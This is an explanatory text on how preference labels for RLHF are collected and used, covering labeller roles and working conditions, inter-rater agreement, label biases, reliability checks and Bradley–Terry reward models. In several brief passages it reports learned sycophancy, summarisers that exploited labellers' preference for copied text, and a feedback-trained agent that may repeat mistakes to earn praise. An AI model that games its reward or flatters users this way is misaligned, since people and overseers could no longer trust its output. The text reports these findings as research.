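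He advises collecting labels separately for different kinds of question. The designers can decide by taste whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Knowledgeable labellers should check medical doses, and a sample of the community should judge offensiveness. He recommends giving a representative group real authority on political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won a disputed election or decline to answer.

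### Problems with the three roles

The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply to real projects. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, but they also wrote that they were aligning it to the labellers' preferences. He treats Sparrow's labels as evidence, even though DeepMind wrote the rules that the labellers applied. Yet when a language model applies principles that the designers wrote, he counts the choice of principles as extension. By that reasoning, Sparrow is also a mixture of the two.

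Some of the inconsistencies he finds are also debatable. He says Anthropic weakened its workers' independent judgement by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, but Bai and colleagues describe the Slack channel as a way to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems.

Coyne also objects that OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood, because the question suits labellers who provide evidence better than labellers who extend the designers' own judgement. But he accepts that designers can adopt an outside standard as their own, and OpenAI said it wanted labellers who were sensitive to different groups' preferences. If OpenAI was adopting those preferences as its standard, the question makes sense, but the requirement to agree with the researchers is harder to justify.

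Labellers rarely have authority in practice. Forty contractors can't represent the public, and companies seldom promise to obey their labellers. In jury learning, one of Coyne's examples, the developer decides which groups make up the jury and so keeps much of the power. Coyne answers a similar objection by noting that governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone. The comparison works only if the company can't easily overrule or dismiss the labellers when it dislikes their decision.

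The biggest question Coyne leaves open, as he admits, is what to do when separately collected labels conflict. If experts find an answer accurate and the community finds it offensive, someone has to decide how much each judgement counts. Coyne points out that combining everything into a single reward also weights the judgements, but less openly. He suggests asking which of the three roles should set the weights, which clarifies the question but still leaves the designers to choose the role.

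Coyne's scheme assumes that labellers will judge differently if a question mentions company policy rather than the community. This is plausible, given how sensitive survey answers are to phrasing, but he says researchers still need to test how much the wording of labelling rules matters.

### Who does the work now

InstructGPT's labellers had unusually direct contact with the people who wrote their rules. All 19 who answered a survey about the job said the rules made their task clear, and about nine in ten thought the pay was fair.

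Large companies now buy much of this work through other firms. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, links Google and Microsoft to 15 suppliers each. OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) show that some of this work involves reading ChatGPT users' prompts, which can contain sensitive personal information.

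The workers are often well educated. Scale AI commissioned Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which includes a survey of 914 Americans who work on Scale's Outlier platform. Of these, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 91% said that flexible hours had attracted them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-paid part of the industry staffed by laid-off professionals, writers short of work, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees. (Some of these specialists now write grading criteria instead of comparing answers.)

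A degree doesn't guarantee high pay. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, started general raters at $16 an hour and paid $20 or more for the same kind of work to "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) gives a bleaker picture than the Scale survey. A union of workers at Google's parent company and an advocacy group surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. Their answers about the work itself bear more directly on labelling:

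- **Metrics.** Only 14% said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Half found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear.
- **Time.** For 69%, the job came with target times. More than half of these workers said that the targets were often too short to do the task accurately.
- **Training.** Some 46% said that they received tasks they weren't properly trained for several times a week or more. Only 13% said that this never happened.

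One former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Several workers said they lost pay if they went over the time limit. Similar problems occur outside the United States. Labour Review's *The Human Cost of Training AI* describes unclear expectations and unpaid waiting among trainers in Indonesia.

Neither American survey is a fair sample of the workforce. The union recruited through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and its respondents include content moderators and people who rate search results. The Scale survey covers one platform, and the platform's owner paid for it. Even so, some of its respondents listed coping with ambiguous guidance among the skills they needed.

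### Do bad conditions make bad labels?

Time limits could make labels less accurate, because someone with five minutes to judge a long answer may reward the one that looks better instead of checking which is correct. But the union asked workers only what they thought about their accuracy, and its survey didn't compare labels made with and without a time limit. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence of psychological strain in content moderation and safety labelling, but likewise treats an effect on preference labels as a plausible concern that developers still need to investigate.

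*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides more direct evidence that guidance and tools matter. The researchers had the same labellers work on three similar batches of comparisons and trained a reward model on each. The reward model's average test score rose by 0.4 points when labellers saw only the conversation and two answers, by 1.1 when they also had guidelines and a description of what mattered for that prompt, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and strong language models. The experiment didn't vary pay or deadlines, but labellers need time to look things up.

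Developers also decide how labellers handle answers outside their expertise. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labellers to skip answers they weren't qualified to judge. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage something similar, but in late 2024 it began asking raters to judge the parts of an answer that they understood. The change could let through errors in the parts they didn't understand, although the union's evidence doesn't show how many.

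Some labellers use AI without permission, and Cox reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for it. AI assistance doesn't necessarily make labels worse, since language models helped to produce better ones in the Skywork experiment. But the Skywork researchers knew which labels had involved a model. A company whose contractors secretly use a model may mistake the model's output for human judgement.

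## Comparing answers and what a preference label records

The only part of a labeller's judgement that reaches the reward model is their ranking of the answers. How far a developer can trust that ranking depends on how the labeller produced it and whether they had a settled preference.

### One labelling task

Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots of the tool that InstructGPT's labellers used. In their example, the prompt is a request to summarise a news article, and the labeller sees five summaries about research on parrots. One describes a study of the sounds parrots make. According to another, parrots understand numbers up to six. The labeller has to check the article to see which summaries are faithful to it.

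On the first screen, the labeller reads one summary at a time, rates its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about whether it fails to follow the instruction, makes up facts, contains violent content, gives harmful advice or expresses a moral judgement. On the second screen, the labeller ranks all the summaries from best to worst. The researchers encouraged labellers to give summaries of similar quality the same rank.

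The reward model learned only from the ranking. The researchers used the marks and flags to evaluate their models, but most of the flagged problems were too rare to show a reliable difference between models.

Suppose the labeller ranks summary A first, B and C joint second, D fourth and E last. Five summaries make ten pairs, and the tie between B and C produces no label, so this ranking gives nine preference labels.

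### How a ranking becomes pairs

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because each answer can be paired with K − 1 others and K(K − 1) counts every pair twice. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties.

These totals overstate how much the labellers contributed. If A beats B and B beats C, a ranking already implies that A beats C, so the third label adds nothing. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and 36 independent yes-or-no judgements could carry 36 bits of information. But nine answers can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so one full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits.

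A labeller who misreads the best of nine answers and ranks it last creates eight wrong labels, one for each comparison with another answer. OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison to save money, so there was seldom a second ranking that could reveal the mistake.

The overlap between pairs also made the reward model overfit in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model matched the labels it had seen at the expense of new ones after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

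Other teams ask for less than a full ranking. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four texts. This records which text the labeller preferred but doesn't rank the other three. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, the most common method now is a scale that runs from one answer being much better to the other being much better. Anthropic's early version had eight points and no midpoint, so labellers couldn't declare a tie.

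### Why people compare instead of scoring

In an early version of their project at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues had people score answers from 1 to 10. A score seems more informative than a comparison because it also shows how good each answer is, but the researchers ran into several problems with scoring.

Labellers use the same rating scale differently. Suppose two people prefer answer X to answer Y. The stricter one would give X a 5 and Y a 3, and the more generous one would give X an 8 and Y a 6. If the strict labeller happens to score only X and the generous one only Y, Y scores higher, 6 to 5, although both people prefer X. Researchers can try to correct for this by rescaling each person's marks, but the marks are also noisy.

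Labellers also adjusted their standards as training improved the model's text, so a 7 late in the project didn't mean the same as a 7 at the start. And when most scores cluster around 7 and 8, a careless labeller can enter 7 every time and look reliable.

Comparisons avoid most of the inconsistency between labellers' scores, since a strict and a generous labeller can still agree on which answer is better. In tests with artificial tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found that comparisons were almost as useful for training as scores.

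Comparisons differ from scores in more than the amount of noise. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people will choose A over B when asked to pick one, then give B the higher rating. The form of the question can change which answer wins, so a preference label depends partly on how the developer asked.

### What the label leaves out

A preference label records which answer a labeller chose, but not why. If one summary is accurate but misses an article's main point, and another covers everything but contains one small error, two careful labellers could choose differently because they weigh the faults differently. Their labels would show only that they disagreed. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe a problem with each summary or to correct it. Labellers who disagree about which problem is worse may still agree that both are real.

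**Strength.** Even when labellers record whether an answer is much better or only slightly better, developers usually train the reward model only on which answer they chose, which discards useful information. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better (74%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59%). The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The researchers still considered the weak preferences too unreliable and tested their model only on the strong ones.

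A preference label doesn't record whether the preferred answer would be acceptable to a reader. If all five parrot summaries misreport the article, the labeller ranks them anyway, and the least wrong one wins every pair it appears in. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from such labels, because they show which direction is better.

**The user's intention.** InstructGPT's labellers marked 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as ambiguous. For these prompts especially, a label may record which answer best fits the labeller's guess at what the user meant. Having the person who wrote the prompt judge the answers would avoid this guessing, but someone who has just stated an opinion may favour the answer that agrees with it. Lambert relays a question inspired by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, about whether different people should do the two jobs to avoid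 sycophancy. Separating the jobs makes long conversations impractical, though, because the conversation can't continue until someone has chosen an answer.

Some of InstructGPT's labellers used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. The resulting labels look the same as those from fluent readers. A label also looks the same whether the labeller checked every claim in an answer or none.

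### How often labellers agree

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The held-out labellers, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues reported much lower agreement when labellers chose the happiest continuation of a story or the best summary of a Reddit post. But their labellers chose from four texts, so two people picking at random would agree only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a choice between two. The last column of the table puts the results on a common scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

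| Who compared | Task | Agreement | Chance | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labellers | Better of two answers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT's held-out labellers | Better of two answers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Ziegler: two labellers | Happiest of four continuations | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler: two labellers | Best of four summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler: a researcher and a labeller | Happiest of four continuations | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
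| Ziegler: a researcher and a labeller | Best of four summaries | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler: two researchers | Happiest of four continuations | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler: two researchers | Best of four summaries | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labellers. The detailed results, used here, give them as agreement between two labellers.)

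The rescaled figures are only a rough guide, because the texts differed and the calculation ignores ties. They suggest that InstructGPT's labellers agreed about as well as the 2019 researchers, who knew exactly what they were looking for. Even those researchers often disagreed, partly because the four texts came from the same model and were often similar.

A rate near 73% shows that the labels contain a good deal of shared judgement, since guessing would give 50%. It doesn't show why people disagree in the other 27% of cases. At least three very different situations would produce the same number:

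- **Random slips.** Every pair has a better answer, and each labeller independently finds it with probability p. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². For 72.6%, p is about 0.84.
- **Toss-ups.** Labellers always agree on 45% of the pairs. The answers in the other 55% are equally good, so people choose at random and agree on half of them.
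- **Two camps.** On every pair, 84% of labellers firmly prefer one answer and 16% firmly prefer the other.

Whether more labels would help depends on why labellers disagree. If the disagreements are slips, paying for more labels would help, because the majority vote of three labellers would be right about 93% of the time. If they are toss-ups, extra labels would waste money. If the labellers fall into two camps, a majority vote would make the data look consistent by removing the minority's view, even though the disagreement is real and lasting.

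Labellers can also agree without being accurate, since people agree easily when they share a simple rule of thumb, even a bad one. InstructGPT's held-out labellers agreed more often than the ones OpenAI had carefully screened, but that doesn't show that screening made labels worse.

### When labellers agree on the wrong thing

Ziegler and colleagues found that such a rule can mislead badly. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels for each. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

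The model had mostly learned to copy. Its summaries copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. A summary consisting of only the text's first three sentences beat the model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles, and beat the human-written summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

Labellers rewarded copying partly because it kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each set and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figures were only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. The labelling rules required people to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, so labellers who rewarded copied text were to some extent following the rules.

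That doesn't explain why the human-written summaries lost so heavily. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were taking a shortcut by judging summaries on whether they copied from the article. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article takes a few seconds, while checking whether a paraphrase is faithful means reading the article. The project also needed labels quickly to keep up with a model that was still training, which made the habit harder to spot in time. The researchers inferred the shortcut from the results and didn't watch labellers at work.

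This happened in 2019 with a model that could barely paraphrase, and a current model would gain much less from copying. The underlying problem is more general, though, because labellers reward what they can see. A developer who uses the same labellers to evaluate the model therefore gets misleadingly good results.

Several of the biases Lambert lists don't depend on weak models. Labellers can favour longer answers, particular formatting, and answers whose opening words make a good impression. They can also favour sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Length and formatting are easier to deal with because a program can measure them. Lambert thinks sycophancy is harder because it reflects a human weakness that few developers would think to mention in their labelling rules. Any of these biases can pass from the labels to the model, and optimisation can then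 strengthen the bias.

### Labels with no preference behind them

In all these problems, the labeller at least prefers one answer, even if for a poor reason. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether labellers always have a preference. They draw on decades of survey research, starting with work by Philip Converse in 1964, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

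Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labellers do this too, and divide labellers' responses into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbots' answers. In each example, one person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the labeller answers because the task requires it | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
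| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask the question better; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly still unsettled | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and preserve real disagreement |

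The usual remedy for noisy labels is to collect more and average them, which removes random error around a real preference. If the labellers have no preference, the average will be precise but won't measure anything meaningful. If wording drives their answers, it will measure the effect of the wording precisely.

#### The PRISM test

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%. But in about half of these, the chatbot's two answers weren't identical, so the person may have liked one better.

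The fairest test uses the 44 cases where the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The classification also depends on their view of what people could plausibly care about. They found that every inconsistent score for a greeting or a thank-you was a non-attitude, but they had reasoned from the start that nobody has real preferences about such exchanges.

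#### The PluriHarms test

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that three pairs were equivalent requests in different words, and that one prompt was clearly worse in each of the other four.

For the equivalent pairs, 71% of the ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. For the other four pairs, 8% of the ratings put the milder prompt at least 15 points above the worse one.

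A single researcher judged whether two prompts were equivalent. On average, people rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, perhaps because "maximize reactor power output" sounds like a legitimate aim. On an easier pair, two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

#### What happens to the majority verdict

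Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms labeller an inconsistency score to see whether inconsistency affects the final result. The score compares how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The less consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Inconsistency was therefore tied to leniency, so it wouldn't cancel out as random noise should.

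These 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's summary describes them as the shift caused by removing inconsistent labellers. Removing one of two equal halves moves the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

The paper's best-known figure, that the majority harm verdict flips for 18.6% of prompts, also needs care. The researchers repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". In the detailed results, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of labellers, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure may come from adding these counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent labellers flips the verdict for only 11% of prompts.

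Both rates are probably higher than a developer would see with ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to include many borderline cases, aiming to have 64% of its prompts in the middle three of eleven harm levels. A small change in who votes can easily reverse the result for such a prompt.

The inconsistency score also has a weakness, because prompts within a topic differ in how harmful they are. Someone who judges each prompt on its details will give varied ratings and may look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything about privacy as harmful will look reliable. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity, so the score doesn't show which half of the labellers judged better. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering by their score produces a better reward model.

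Age, education, politics and a range of psychological measures explained almost nothing about why some labellers were more inconsistent than others. On this evidence, a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring differently.

#### How far the argument reaches

Both datasets consist of scores on a 100-point scale, a kind of judgement OpenAI abandoned in 2019 because people couldn't make it consistently. Neither test shows how often people would reverse a choice between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many RLHF judgements probably reflect stable preferences, particularly where one answer is clearly better. They are concerned about contested matters such as political neutrality, emotional support and harm.

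The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to ordinary preference labeling. People chose the same answer again in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons, even though they were judging replies to their own questions and so knew what they had wanted. They were more consistent when they had seen a big difference between the answers. A dataset in which most pairs are close will therefore contain many labels that the same person would not give again a week later.

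### Checks a team can run

The simplest check is to show labellers some comparisons twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their first choice. In their example, five labellers each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgement, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgements and $250.

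They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch someone choosing at random, but not to rank the rest of the team. If a labeller's true rate of repeating a choice is 70%, the measured rate from 20 repeats could easily fall anywhere between 50% and 90%.

If the two answers are swapped when a pair is repeated, a labeller who picks the left-hand one both times is choosing by position. Many teams randomise the order across the whole dataset, which stops this habit from favouring one model but leaves the meaningless labels in the data. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order on repeated pairs and also included pairs of identical answers to see whether people noticed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, but those labellers were rating how similar two answers were, which is probably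 easier than judging which is better.

Rewording the question shows whether labellers are responding to its meaning. A team might ask half its labellers "Is this response helpful?" and the other half "Does this response assist the user effectively?", then compare the results. The two versions must ask for the same thing. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a criterion, so labellers could reasonably answer differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rewording the question for 10–15% of items. For important datasets, they also recommend repeating 20–30% of the work after a week or two and interviewing 10 to 20 labellers about how they decide.

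A team should look at individual labellers as well as totals, because totals can be steady when individuals aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures how people feel about advertisements in chatbots' answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and compared the overall preferences in each. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect, which shows that a similar crowd would give similar averages. The reliability would be just as high if everyone in the crowd shared a bias.

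None of these checks would have caught the labellers who favoured copied summaries. A person who always favours copying will make the same choice next week, in either order and under either wording, and so will someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative". To find such errors, a team needs some comparisons whose right answer it has established independently, by having an expert check the facts or by planting a known mistake in the more polished answer. Ziegler and colleagues' supplier, Scale AI, mixed test items into the work, but mostly chose items on which its trusted labellers agreed. If those labellers also favoured copying, others would have passed the test by doing the same.

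## Why a reward model stands between the labellers and the trained model

The simplest way to train a program on human judgement is to let a person supply the reward. Researchers did this for years with robots and simple games. Their experience helps explain why a language model gets its reward from a second model trained on labellers' judgements instead of directly from the labellers.

### A person as the source of reward

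Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) describes TAMER, a system in which a trainer watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. TAMER learns to predict the signal the trainer would give for each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. This predictor was already a simple reward model, but it learned only from signals about what the program had just done, so somebody had to watch the program practise.

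COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) has no such predictor, so each feedback signal changes the policy directly. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues report that one of them used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained a more powerful version of TAMER to play the video game Bowling. After 15 minutes of training, every program matched or beat its trainer's average score.

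Live feedback works for short lessons like these, but it has several weaknesses. One is that people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken another 6 to 24 actions by the time a signal arrived, and the program had to estimate which action the trainer meant.

Trainers also change their standards. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking on certain squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. Each person saw it perform badly, passably or well for two rounds, then take the same passable route in the third. They scored the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average score was 9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen a passable one, and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one.

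Praising improvement is a sensible way to teach, and COACH makes use of it. But a program that treats praise as points to collect may learn to repeat a mistake so that it can earn more praise for correcting it. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that even COACH could behave worse than it should under all three kinds of feedback they studied, and proposed a variant that avoids the problem.

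### Predicting the person instead

The bigger obstacle was the amount of practice that more capable programs need. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They ran three processes at once:

1. The policy played a game or moved a simulated robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
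2. A person saw pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call a tie or say that they couldn't tell.
3. A predictor learned to give higher rewards to the kind of behaviour that people chose.

People took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair. The researchers used 700 comparisons for each of eight robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, so each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

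On the robot tasks, the policies did nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to other cars before it had learned to pass any. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, though nobody had written a reward for backflips.

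Training an Atari policy took 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The labellers' 5,500 comparisons covered 11,000 clips of 25 steps each, about 5 hours of play or 0.55% of the total. Measured in steps, the reward model cut the amount of play people had to watch by a factor of about 180. Christiano and colleagues put the saving at roughly a thousandfold, but the figure depends on whether one counts steps, clips or judgements. They estimated that five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost $36 and the computing $25, so reducing the labour further would save little.

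### Cost: scoring every answer by hand

A language model produces fewer outputs during reinforcement learning than a game-playing program, but each takes much longer to judge. Ouyang and colleagues trained each InstructGPT policy for 256,000 episodes, with one answer per episode.

Suppose a labeller needs two minutes to read a prompt and score one answer. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) gives a rough guide to such times. Labellers took about 1.8 minutes to compare two summaries when they made several comparisons per passage. For a single comparison, the paper estimates 2.5 minutes to read the passage and 1.5 to compare the summaries.

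| Minutes per answer | Hours for one training run | Weeks for 40 people working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,267 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8,533 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 17,067 | 10.7 |

These totals are large, but they don't prove that a reward model saves work over a single run. To produce the rankings for InstructGPT's reward model, labellers read between 133,000 and 299,000 answers, about as many as a policy produces in one run.

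The reward model saves labellers' time because it can be reused. OpenAI trained policies of three sizes, each with and without ordinary pretraining text mixed in. At two minutes an answer, scoring all six runs by hand would have taken about 51,000 hours, not counting failed or experimental runs. The researchers also used the reward model to choose between versions of their other models and to judge a contest between two colleagues to write the best few-shot prompt for GPT-3.

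Other projects saved more human labelling on each run. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy for 2 million episodes, but they needed only 5,000 human choices among four texts, or 20,000 texts in all, to make a model continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style.

### Speed: keeping up with training

Even if a company paid for all those hours, training would have to pause while labellers scored each batch. InstructGPT's policy learned from batches of 512 answers, and it wrote each batch after being updated on the previous one, so labellers couldn't have worked ahead. At two minutes an answer, 40 people would have needed about 26 minutes for each of the 500 batches. A reward model can score a batch as soon as the policy has written it.

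Ziegler and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem even with a reward model, because for some runs they kept collecting labels while the policy trained. Their system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labellers and paused training whenever the labels fell behind. A bug in any part stopped the whole process. Sometimes the supplier identified a poor labeller only after the reward model had learned from that person's work.

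They recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs instead. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts, which gave them time to train labellers and check their work. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. A reward model that stays fixed during a run also gives an answer the same score throughout, unlike the dog trainers, whose ratings of the same step depended on what they had seen before.

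### Answers nobody has read

People don't score answers live because it would be too slow and expensive. Developers also can't use the labels they already have as the reward, because almost every answer the policy writes is new. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of just 20 tokens. A stored label records which of two particular answers a labeller preferred, and the policy will probably never write either again.

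The reward model has to extend the labellers' judgements to new text. Ziegler and colleagues tested how well this can work by replacing the labellers with a program that always chose the text with the more positive sentiment. Because they knew the program's scoring rule, they could also train a policy on it directly. A policy trained with a reward model, which had learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices, did nearly as well. The test shows that a reward model can recover a consistent standard from comparisons, but human labellers are much less consistent than the program.

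(Some later methods train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.)

### Turning comparisons into scores

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which its last layer converts into token probabilities. A reward model replaces that last layer with one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The new weights start at random, so the first scores are meaningless, but the rest of the model already encodes a great deal about language.

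OpenAI chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT. A version with 175 billion could potentially have predicted labels better, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it would have needed much more compute. The researchers trained the reward model on the labels for only one pass, because with more passes it quickly became worse at predicting new ones.

Labellers don't give scores, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

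P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The loss for a single label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice:

L = −log P(preferred answer beats the other)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% probability that a labeller will prefer A. If the labeller does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller prefers B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31.

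| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance of preferring A | Loss if the labeller prefers A | Loss if the labeller prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

After each label, training adjusts the model to widen or narrow the gap. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model had given to the other outcome. Here that probability is 0.73 for a label of B and 0.27 for a label of A, so the adjustment is almost three times as large after a label of B.

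If 73% of labellers prefer answer A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' scores is 1. A bigger gap would lower the loss slightly on the labels that favour A but raise it sharply on the rest. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose A, which isn't the same as how much better A is. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake might win 98% of comparisons, for a gap of 4. A far more useful answer that some labellers find too blunt might win only 73%, for a gap of 1. During reinforcement learning, the spelling correction would then earn four times as much extra reward as the more useful answer.

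The model also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so A is 2 above C and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. Real labellers' choices may not fit this pattern. Labellers also sometimes press the wrong button, even when one answer is much better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which capped the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

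### Why only differences matter

If the two scores were 101.2 and 100.2, the difference would still be 1 and the predicted preference still 73%, so developers have to choose the zero point themselves. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the Reddit users' own summaries scored 0 on average, much as OpenAI later did with InstructGPT's demonstrations. An answer that scores above 0 is therefore probably better than a typical human-written one, but it may still be unacceptable.

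Scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. The reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer about cooking and fit the labels just as well. This wouldn't change which cooking answer the policy should favour, but a developer who saw higher scores for cooking than for law couldn't conclude that the policy was better at answering cooking questions.

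The size of the difference between two scores matters. Doubling every score would raise a predicted preference of 73% to 88% and give the reward more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### How well the reward model predicts people

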